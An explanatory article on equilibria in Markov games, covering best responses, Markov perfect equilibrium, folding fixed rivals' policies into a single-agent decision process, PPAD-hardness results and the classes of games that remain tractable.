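# Approximating equilibria in Markov games by treating the other agents as non-strategic

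## Markov games, best responses and equilibrium

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents acting over time in a shared environment. Each agent's earnings and the changes in the environment depend on the actions of all the agents. Economists use Markov games to study pricing and fishing, and they are the standard model in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in one environment. The usual prediction is an equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

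Equilibria of Markov games are usually too hard to compute, so people often approximate them. They assume that all agents but one behave in some fixed, default way, solve the remaining one-agent problem, and give the solution to every agent. Defining this approximation precisely and measuring its error requires concepts from both game theory and single-agent decision theory.

### One agent: the Markov decision process

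A Markov decision process describes one agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The process is "Markov" because the reward and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon because it sets the time scale over which future rewards still matter. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

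A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The largest value that any policy can achieve from state $s$, written $V^*(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

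$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\right].$$

The agent does best by picking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected discounted value of the next state. The unknown $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, but it can be found by putting any initial guess into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy depends on the effective horizon and hardly at all on the number of states.

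*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent walking along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The value of stepping right from the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976$. The same calculation for the left-hand cell gives about 0.857.

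For one agent, then, "the best policy" has a clear meaning, because some policy is optimal from every state and doesn't need to randomise. Neither property is guaranteed once there is a second agent.

### Several agents: the Markov game

Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. For example, two fleets might fish the same waters. The state is the stock of fish, each fleet chooses how much to catch every season, and each cares about its own catch. Next season's stock depends on what both fleets leave in the sea, so a fleet that holds back gives up some of its own catch, while both fleets benefit from the larger stock. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, built a model of this kind with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. Each party takes account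 of the other, but reacts only to the size of the stock and ignores how the other behaved in the past.

A Markov game has $n$ agents, a set of states $S$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A_i$ and its own reward function $r_i(s, a)$, where the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists the actions all agents take at that step. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ also depends on the joint action. All agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. With $n = 1$ this is a Markov decision process, and with a single state it is one fixed game that the agents play repeatedly.

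Each agent has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, and $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is the joint policy. The subscript $-i$ stands for "everyone except $i$", so $\pi_{-i}$ is the list of the other agents' policies. The value to agent $i$ is

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \mid s_0 = s \,\big],$$

where every agent follows its part of $\pi$. Some versions run for a fixed number of steps and drop the discount, as in the definition that Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) use in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, and the concepts below carry over.

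The formula gives each agent a value that depends on every agent's policy, so a policy has no value of its own. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-state example in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. One fixed policy for the first agent is worth 6.71 to it against a particular careless opponent, but −1.26 against an opponent that replies optimally. The most that any policy could guarantee the first agent is 4.74.

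### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response for agent $i$ is a policy that earns it the most, given what the others do:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the game starts. There may be many. Against an opponent who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every policy is a best response, because all of them earn zero on average.

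A joint policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if each agent's policy is a best response to the rest:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'.$$

At an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game with one state and one move, in which two agents each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the best response both to a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and to a defector (1 rather than 0), so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

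An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, or the only one. In a game from the textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, two agents each choose A or B and get 10 apiece if they match and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, as is both choosing B, and either gives each agent 10. In a third equilibrium, both toss a fair coin and get 5 on average. So we can know that agents have reached an equilibrium and still know rather little about how well they are doing. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium unless the agents randomise.

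### Equilibrium from every state

A Nash equilibrium as defined above only has to hold from the starting state, and this leaves room for bluff. Suppose one fleet announces that it will empty the sea if the other ever exceeds its share. The threat may keep the other fleet in line, in which case the first fleet never has to carry it out, and nobody discovers that it would be ruinous to do so. Markov perfect equilibrium rules such threats out. It requires that each policy depend only on the current state and that the equilibrium condition hold from every state, including states that the agents never expect to reach:

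$$V_i^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,\ \text{agent } i \text{ and policy } \pi_i'.$$

Shapley proved that such an equilibrium always exists when two agents have exactly opposed rewards, and A. M. Fink later extended the result to any number of agents with any rewards (reviewed in Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022, *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*).

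Agents who remember the past can reward and punish one another, which can support outcomes that memoryless policies cannot. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, patient agents with only one step of memory can sustain cooperation. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) extended the fish war to strategies that depend on the game's history.

### Near-equilibria and the deviation gain

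An exact equilibrium is often too much to ask, so it helps to have a measure of how far a joint policy falls short. The deviation gain of agent $i$ is the most that it could add to its value by changing its own policy while everyone else stays put:

$$G_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0) - V_i^{\pi}(s_0).$$

An agent's deviation gain is never negative, and a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every agent's deviation gain is zero. At mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 and could get 5 by defecting, so each has a deviation gain of 2. Two closely related terms in the literature are "NashConv", which is usually the sum of the gains over all agents (4 in this example), and "exploitability", which most properly applies to two-agent games with opposed rewards, though many writers use it more loosely.

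An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is a joint policy at which no agent's deviation gain exceeds $\varepsilon$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } \pi_i'.$$

Mutual cooperation is thus a 2-equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. For the Markov perfect version, the inequality must hold from every state.

It is tempting to read a small $\varepsilon$ as "close to an equilibrium", and Albrecht and colleagues have a neat counterexample. Agent 1 chooses A or B, agent 2 chooses C or D, and the payoffs (agent 1 first) are:

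| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C), where both agents get 100. At (B, D) both get 1. Agent 1 would lose by switching alone and agent 2 would gain only 1, so (B, D) is a 1-equilibrium, and it would still be one if the 100s were millions. A small deviation gain means that no agent can gain much by switching alone, but it does not guarantee that the agents' rewards are near those of any true equilibrium. This matters whenever an approximation is judged by its deviation gain.

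Two looser kinds of equilibrium come up often because they are easier to compute and many learning methods end up at them. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each agent its own part. If the others obey, no agent can gain by doing something else after hearing its part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent must decide before hearing its part whether to obey or commit to one fixed action, and obeying is at least as good if the others obey. This condition is weaker, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse can fail once agents have three or more actions.

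### Fixed rivals leave a single-agent problem

If the policies of all the other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Approximating equilibria by treating the other agents as non-strategic relies on this fact.

The reason is easy to see. Take agent $i$ in state $s$. Each rival $j$ draws its action from $\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)$, a set of probabilities that depends on the state and on nothing else. From agent $i$'s side the rivals' actions are therefore just more randomness in the environment, of the same sort as weather, and agent $i$ can average over them. The averaged, or folded, transition probabilities and rewards are

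$$P_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

$$r_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\, r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The product is the probability that the rivals together play $a_{-i}$, and the sum runs over all their possible joint actions. The results depend only on the state and agent $i$'s own action, so they define a Markov decision process. An optimal policy for it is an exact best response to $\pi_{-i}$.

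Some invented numbers for the fishery illustrate the folding. Suppose that when fish are plentiful, the rival fleet makes a small catch with probability 0.7 and a large one with probability 0.3. If the home fleet makes a small catch, the stock stays plentiful with probability 0.9 after a small rival catch and 0.5 after a large one. The folded probability that the stock stays plentiful after a small home catch is then $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$. The home fleet can use this probability without modelling the rival separately, so every method for single-agent problems applies. If the rival's landings lower the price of fish, the folded reward accounts for that by averaging over the rival's catch in the same way.

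*On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, an early paper on two-player games that never end, includes this idea as the special case in which one player is a dummy.

The folding also works for rivals with a limited memory, as long as agent $i$ can tell what they remember, because that memory can become part of the state. Garrido-Merchán's example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule of copying whatever the other agent did last time. Against this rule the state is one's own previous move, so there are two states. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and a rival who starts by cooperating, always cooperating is worth $3/(1-0.6) = 7.5$ and always defecting is worth 6.5. The best response, which can be found with a few lines of arithmetic and no game theory, is to alternate between defecting, which earns 5, and cooperating, which earns 0 but gets the rival to cooperate again. This is worth $5/(1-0.36)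 \approx 7.81$.

A strategic agent chooses its policy to maximise its own reward, given what the others do. A non-strategic, or benign, agent follows a fixed default policy, such as keeping to a quota or running software as its makers supplied it. Tit-for-tat is non-strategic because it reacts to its opponent but never reconsiders its own rule in the light of what the rule earns. "Benign" describes behaviour, not motive. A fishing fleet that keeps to its quota only because it fears the fine is benign, and so is one that follows a quota far too generous for the stock to survive. A fleet that works out its most profitable catch is strategic even if it gives all the profit to a hospital. The modeller assumes that the rivals are benign, and the real rivals may behave otherwise. If they do, the folded functions describe a different game from the one being played. If the rivals are still learning,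 the functions also change while the agent is solving the problem they define.

Folding gives a practical test for equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues describe it as turning one problem with $n$ agents into $n$ problems with one agent. For each agent in a proposed joint policy, we fix the other agents' policies, solve the decision process that remains, and compare the best value the agent could get with what it gets now. The difference is that agent's deviation gain. Every step is routine in a model small enough to write down.

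Finding a joint policy that passes the test is harder than testing one. Writing down agent 1's folded problem requires knowing agent 2's policy, but if agent 2 is strategic, its policy is the solution to a folded problem that depends on agent 1's policy.

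## Why the exact equilibrium usually cannot be computed

The agents' problems depend on one another, but that alone does not make them hard. We could guess a policy for agent 2, compute agent 1's best response to it, then agent 2's best response to that, and continue until neither policy changes. This soon leads to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but it never ends in matching pennies, where each of two agents shows heads or tails, agent 1 wins if the coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. If agent 1 shows heads, agent 2 replies with tails, agent 1 changes to tails, agent 2 changes to heads, agent 1 changes back to heads, and the cycle repeats. The procedure never reaches the only equilibrium, in which both agents toss fair coins.

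No known algorithm computes an exact equilibrium quickly for every Markov game. The game may be too large to write down, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even a small game can be hard, because an equilibrium is a fixed point, and the proof that a fixed point exists gives no quick way to find it. If the agents have private information, their policies have to depend on long histories. Each of these obstacles can occur without the others, and each has its own remedies.

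### Joint actions multiply

A full description of a Markov game lists the rewards and transition probabilities for every joint action in every state. Garrido-Merchán calculates how this list grows when each agent has five actions. Two agents have 25 joint actions per state, five have 3,125, ten have 9,765,625 and twenty have about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. An algorithm that runs in time proportional to the length of the list is fast by the usual standard, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even if all the agents share one reward, so that a central planner can treat each joint action as a single action and solve an ordinary Markov decision process, the planner still has to compare 9,765,625 actions in each state when there are ten agents.

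The number of states also multiplies with each added agent when each has its own local state, such as a robot's position or a Bitcoin miner's private chain of blocks. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells can be in $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ arrangements. The number of policies grows even faster, because a deterministic policy picks an action for each state. With five actions and 100 states, each agent has $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$. That is too many to treat each policy as an action in a one-shot game and solve that game with a textbook method.

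A game with many agents can be hard to solve even when it has a short description, for example because each agent deals with only a few neighbours. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) builds on a theorem of Deligkas and colleagues about one-shot games in which every agent has two actions and plays a small two-agent game with each of at most three neighbours. A hundred such agents play at most 150 small games, so at most 1,200 numbers describe all the payoffs. Even so, it is computationally hard in general to find a joint policy at which no agent's deviation gain exceeds $\delta$, for any constant $\delta$ below 1/12 of the payoff range.

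### PPAD: solutions that must exist but are hard to find

Every finite Markov game has an equilibrium, but finding one is difficult. Complexity theorists classify search problems that always have a solution by the argument that guarantees it, and equilibrium problems belong to the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced.

The model problem for the class is End of the Line. It has $2^n$ dots joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each dot and at most one out of it, so the dots form paths, loops and isolated points. One known dot has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a path, which must stop somewhere because there are finitely many dots. The task is to find any other dot at which a path starts or stops. The arrows are given only through two short programs that compute the next and the previous dot. Following the path from the known dot always works, but it may pass through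 most of the dots. With $n = 100$ there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ of them, and a computer that visited a billion dots a second could need 40 trillion years.

PPAD contains every search problem that we can translate into End of the Line in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for all of them. It is PPAD-complete if it is PPAD-hard and in PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. PPAD-hardness is evidence of difficulty only to the extent that this assumption, written PPAD ≠ P, is right.

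PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence that a problem is intractable than NP-hardness, the more common standard. Deng and colleagues argue that finding a Markov perfect equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, we could turn any logical formula into a game whose equilibria reveal whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Every game has an equilibrium, so for every unsatisfiable formula, an equilibrium of its game would be a short, checkable proof that no assignment satisfies it. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

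Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when two agents each act once in a single state. The difficulty grows with the number of actions, and a game with three actions per agent is easy to solve. Approximate equilibria are also easier to find. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites a polynomial-time algorithm that, in any two-agent, one-shot game, finds strategies from which neither agent can gain more than a third of the payoff range by deviating. It also cites a newer algorithm with a better guarantee.

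### Markov perfect equilibrium as a fixed point

A Markov game with one state and a discount factor of zero is a one-shot game. Computing a Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard. Deng and colleagues showed that having many states does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. Finding a joint policy at which no agent can gain more than $1/L$ from any state is PPAD-complete, where $L$ can be any positive whole number.

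Their proof adapts a construction of John Nash's. Take a joint policy $\pi$, and let $g_i(s,a)$ be the amount that agent $i$ would gain, starting from state $s$, if it always played $a$ in that state and kept the rest of its policy. If the change would bring a loss, set $g_i(s,a)$ to zero. Now shift every agent's probabilities towards the actions that gain:

$$\pi_i'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s) + g_i(s,a)}{1 + \sum_{b} g_i(s,b)}.$$

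When both agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each would gain 2 by defecting, so each agent's probability of defecting rises from 0 to $2/(1+2) = 2/3$. When both defect, neither can gain by switching, so the probabilities don't change. In general, the shift leaves a joint policy unchanged exactly when that policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the shift leaves some joint policy unchanged, because the shift is continuous and maps the set of joint policies into itself. The theorem does not show how to find that policy. Deng and colleagues reduce the search to End of the Line, after bounding how much the shift's output can change when the policies change slightly. With $n$ agents, $S$ states, at most $A$ actions each and rewards up to $R$, the output changes by at most $9nS^2A^2R/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the change in the policies. For two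 agents, ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 720,000, so a search that relies on this bound alone needs an extremely fine grid.

Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation works for a single agent but does not help here, because each round would require the value of a one-shot game in every state, and such a game can have several equilibria with different values. The game in which two agents get 10 for matching has equilibria worth 10 and 5 to each agent. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed that no method of the value-iteration type can find stationary equilibria (those whose policies do not change over time) in all Markov games with general rewards.

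### Taking turns does not help

Games can remain difficult even when only one agent acts in each state. When two agents with opposed rewards take turns, neither needs to randomise, but with general rewards they may have to. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, recall a game by Zinkevich and colleagues in which two agents each control one state and have two actions there. Its only stationary equilibrium requires randomising.

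Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that equilibria in such turn-based games are hard to compute. Their proof starts from a circuit whose gates may feed back into one another, so the value on a wire can depend indirectly on itself. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard, even with a small constant error allowed at each. They then construct a game whose equilibria encode such values.

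A simplified NOT gate shows how this works. Agent 1 controls state $u$ and plays action 1 there with probability $x$, which represents the value on wire $u$. Agent 2 controls state $v$, where it can either move to $u$ or take a sure payment. In $u$, agent 2 earns 1 if agent 1 plays action 0, which happens with probability $1-x$, and nothing otherwise. The sure payment is worth half as much as that 1 after discounting, so agent 2 should move to $u$ when $x < 1/2$ and take the payment when $x > 1/2$. If moving to $u$ counts as action 1, the value on wire $v$ is the opposite of the value on wire $u$. The full construction also has to deal with what happens after $u$. If another gate makes agent 1 copy $v$, both conditions hold only when both agents randomise evenly, as in matching pennies. A large circuit has thousands of such mutual dependencies, and a procedure that found equilibria quickly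 would resolve them all.

The same construction covers coarse correlated equilibria, which are a relaxation of Nash equilibria. In a one-shot game they are easy to find with a linear program, because they are defined by linear inequalities. But in a turn-based game only one agent acts in each state, so a mediator has no actions to correlate. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is then in effect a Nash equilibrium and just as hard to find.

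Daskalakis and colleagues proved outright that finding an equilibrium to within a constant error is hard when it must hold from every state. If it only has to hold from the start, agents may behave badly in states that they rarely reach, and some gates will fail. Hardness at constant error then requires the circuit problem to stay hard when a small constant fraction of gates may fail. This is the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein put forward in 2016. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves several versions of it equivalent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the original conjecture, which requires a more efficient translation between problems than the polynomial-time version that these results need. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions the announcement but still treats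 the conjecture as a hypothesis.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete even when one of two agents alone determines the next state and both affect the rewards. The hardness therefore does not require agents to take turns steering the game. Because these equilibria can involve real correlation, the proof could not rely on the hardness of computing Nash equilibria. The problem becomes easy if the agent that controls the state does not affect rewards. The other agents can then settle on a coarse correlated equilibrium in each state separately, and the controller solves an ordinary Markov decision process.

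These are the conditions under which the problems are PPAD-hard:

| Source | Game | Equilibrium | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Any finite Markov game | Markov perfect | $1/L$, with $L$ part of the input |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Two agents taking turns, $\gamma = 1/2$ | Stationary coarse correlated, from every state | A small constant |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | The same | The same, from the start only | A constant divided by the number of states; a small constant if the PCP for PPAD conjecture holds |
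| Hansen and Nie | Two agents taking turns | Stationary Nash, from every state | Any error below about 0.0006 of the payoff range |
| Farina and colleagues | Two agents with two actions, one of whom controls the state, any fixed $\gamma \ge 1/16$ | Stationary coarse correlated, from every state | A small constant |

The "small constant" is often very small. Hansen and Nie gave the first explicit value for turn-based games, 0.0006 of the payoff range, which is finer than most users need. Their theorem does not rule out achieving an error of 1%. They also found that a turn-based game with three agents can have a single stationary equilibrium whose probabilities are irrational, even though every number in the game is a fraction. Such an equilibrium cannot be written exactly as a finite list of fractions, so with three or more agents it is harder to say what "compute the exact equilibrium" means.

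### Independent learning runs into the same wall

In practice, agents often learn by playing, and each treats the others as part of the environment. This approach is well understood for one-shot games. An agent has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average reward comes as close as we like to that of the best fixed action in hindsight. If every agent uses a no-regret method, their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Simple, fast no-regret methods exist.

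Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that, if PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm can give both agents in every two-agent Markov game vanishing regret while they play policies that depend only on the current state. With three agents, the result extends to policies that depend on history, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems in polynomial time. Both theorems apply even if the designer knows the whole game and one program controls all the agents, so the hardness does not come from a lack of communication between learners.

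The proof starts from a one-shot game whose Nash equilibrium we want to find and builds a Markov game around it. Suppose the agents randomise independently and have low regret over a modest number of episodes. Their average behaviour is then a mixture of a modest number of joint policies. An agent that deviates can watch its rival's moves, work out which policy in the mixture is in use, and respond to it. Low regret means that this deviation gains little, which is possible only if the agents are already close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game much of the time, so we can extract one.

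Foster and colleagues show, without any assumption about PPAD, that when the learners do not know the game in advance, any algorithm that guarantees vanishing regret must observe a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their regret measure compares each agent with the best policy of any kind, including those that react to history. Other researchers have found efficient methods for the weaker comparison with policies that ignore history.

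### Hidden information

So far every agent has seen the whole state, but suppose each fishing fleet sees only its own catches. A poor catch may mean that the stock is low or that the rival was there first. The rival's next move depends on its own catches, which the first fleet has to guess, and the rival has to make a similar guess about the first fleet. A single agent with an imperfect view can summarise its past in a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. But several agents with different views have no common belief to plan from, so in general each one's policy has to depend on everything it has done and seen.

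By Garrido-Merchán's figures, an agent with two actions and two possible observations per step has 64 possible histories after three steps and 1,048,576 after ten. A deterministic policy chooses an action for every history the agent could have before each step, so a three-step problem has about two million policies. For a ten-step problem, the number of policies has more than 105,000 digits.

Finding an optimal policy for one agent with an imperfect view of the state over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists consider harder than anything in PPAD. With two or more agents who share a reward but not their observations, the problem is NEXP-hard, which is proven to rule out any polynomial-time algorithm. If play has no fixed end, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, however long it runs. The agents in the shared-reward problems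 have no conflict of interest, so strategic behaviour cannot be the cause of the difficulty.

Some restrictions make the problem easier. If each agent has its own part of the state, sees it fully, and affects the others only through the shared reward, the problem is NP-complete. If the agents can tell each other everything they observe, they again share one view and one belief. Two agents with opposed rewards who never forget what they have seen can find an equilibrium by linear programming in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible course of play, but the tree grows exponentially with the length of the game.

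Fixing the rivals' policies doesn't remove this obstacle either, because what the rivals have seen becomes a hidden part of the state. Finding a best response still requires solving a partially observed single-agent problem.

### What stays tractable

In the tractable cases, some feature of the game, or of the equilibrium we want to compute, removes the circular dependence between the agents' problems.

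When two agents have exactly opposed rewards, each can plan for the worst. A one-shot game of this kind has a single value, which a linear program can find, and it does not matter which equilibrium the other agent plays. We can therefore proceed as in the one-agent case. We guess the value of every state, use the guesses to write down a one-shot game for each state, solve those games, and take their values as the new guesses. Shapley showed that each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 66 rounds cut the error a thousandfold. The guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known when $\gamma$ is part of the input. The method fails with a third agent, even if the three rewards always sum to zero, because the third agent's reward can offset whatever the other two gain or lose together.

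Potential games work for a different reason. In a Markov potential game there is a single function $\Phi$ that tracks every agent's incentives:

$$V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) = \Phi(s, \pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(s, \pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Whenever an agent increases its own expected return by changing its policy, $\Phi$ rises by the same amount. A joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ is therefore an equilibrium, and agents who take turns improving their policies move towards one. The simplest example is a game in which all agents receive the same reward.

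Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, extend the idea by letting the two sides of the equation differ by up to $\alpha$. Every finite Markov game satisfies this looser condition for some $\alpha$, and if a joint policy maximises $\Phi$ from every state, no agent can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating from it. This guarantee is informative when $\alpha$ is small, but for many games $\alpha$ may be as large as the rewards at stake. For games in which agents compete for shared resources such as roads, their bound on $\alpha$ falls as the number of agents rises. For teams whose members' rewards differ slightly, it falls as those differences shrink. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that few real-world games are provably exact potential games, and that checking whether a given game is one is difficult.

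*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) combines the two cases in games where a team with one shared reward faces a single adversary with the opposite interest. Each team member takes a small step that improves its own policy, the adversary plays a best response to the new team policy, and the cycle repeats. A linear program then computes a policy for the adversary that completes an approximate equilibrium. The running time is polynomial in the sum of the agents' action counts, to which ten team members with five actions each contribute 50, rather than in the number of joint actions, which is 9,765,625 for the team alone. The equilibrium may not be the best one for the team.

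We can also keep the game general but accept a weaker kind of equilibrium and let policies change from step to step. Approximate coarse correlated equilibria are then easy to compute by working backwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards more than 46 steps away carry less than 1% of the total weight, so we can cut the game off there. The last step is a set of one-shot games, and a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for each. The resulting values are the future rewards for the step before, and we repeat this back to the first step. This method doesn't work for stationary policies, which have no last step to start from. It doesn't work for Nash equilibrium either, because every step would require a Nash equilibrium of a general one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard to find.

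If the agents have to learn the game by playing it, the calculation is harder but still polynomial. Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first such method in which the number of episodes does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, cut the required number of episodes to roughly $H^6 S^2 A / \varepsilon^2$ for $H$ steps, $S$ states, at most $A$ actions per agent and error $\varepsilon$. These methods find a coarse correlated equilibrium, which changes what we are predicting. The agents need a shared source of randomness to coordinate, and the equilibrium can give weight to actions that no sensible agent would choose on its own.

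Another approach changes the agents. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, model agents who are cautious and make mistakes, as people do. Each agent plans as if an imaginary adversary could distort the rivals' policies, at a cost that increases with the distortion. It also responds noisily, so that better actions are more likely but never certain. For two agents the equilibrium is tractable if

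$$\epsilon_1 \epsilon_2 \ge \xi_1 \xi_2,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ measures the noise in agent $i$'s choices, and $\xi_i$ falls as the agent becomes more risk-averse. For one common measure of risk aversion $\tau_i$, together with one common form of noise, $\xi_i = 1/\tau_i$. If both agents have $\tau = 2$, then noise of $\epsilon = 0.5$ each is just enough.

The condition does not depend on the game's payoffs. When it holds, the imaginary adversaries can be added as players to make a larger game, and the averages of any coarse correlated equilibrium of that game form an equilibrium of the cautious, noisy agents. No-regret learning finds coarse correlated equilibria efficiently. Mazumdar and colleagues solve Markov games with a fixed number of steps by applying this method at each step, starting from the last. In 13 one-shot games from laboratory experiments, parameters within the tractable range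 reproduced people's average choices to within 1%. This is consistent with the hardness results because perfectly rational agents have no noise and so fail the condition.

Gonzales and colleagues extended the approach to large state spaces in 2026 by approximating values with a limited number of features, so the resources needed for learning depend on the number of features rather than the number of states. They also proved that small errors in estimated payoffs change the equilibrium only slightly. Nash equilibrium lacks this property because an agent comparing payoffs of 1.00 and 1.01 switches actions completely if an estimation error reverses them, while a noisy agent might go from choosing the better action 50.25% of the time to 49.75%.

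### Hard classes contain easy games

PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result. If PPAD ≠ P, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some games, but those games may look nothing like the one we want to solve. The hardness proofs use games built to simulate logic circuits, and models of real problems such as fisheries are not built that way. If each agent has one action that is best whatever the others do, the equilibrium is obvious however large the game is. Levhari and Mirman solved their fish war model by hand. Hansen and Nie show that Lemke's algorithm, an old method that moves from one corner of a set of linear constraints to the next, can in principle find exact equilibria in two-agent games with turns. Its worst-case running time is not polynomial, but that does not determine how long it takes on a typical game.

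A polynomial algorithm is not necessarily practical. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and an error of 0.1, the formula of Cui and colleagues gives about $5 \times 10^{12}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Because this guarantee covers every game, a particular game may need far fewer episodes, and the formula is not a good way to estimate how many.

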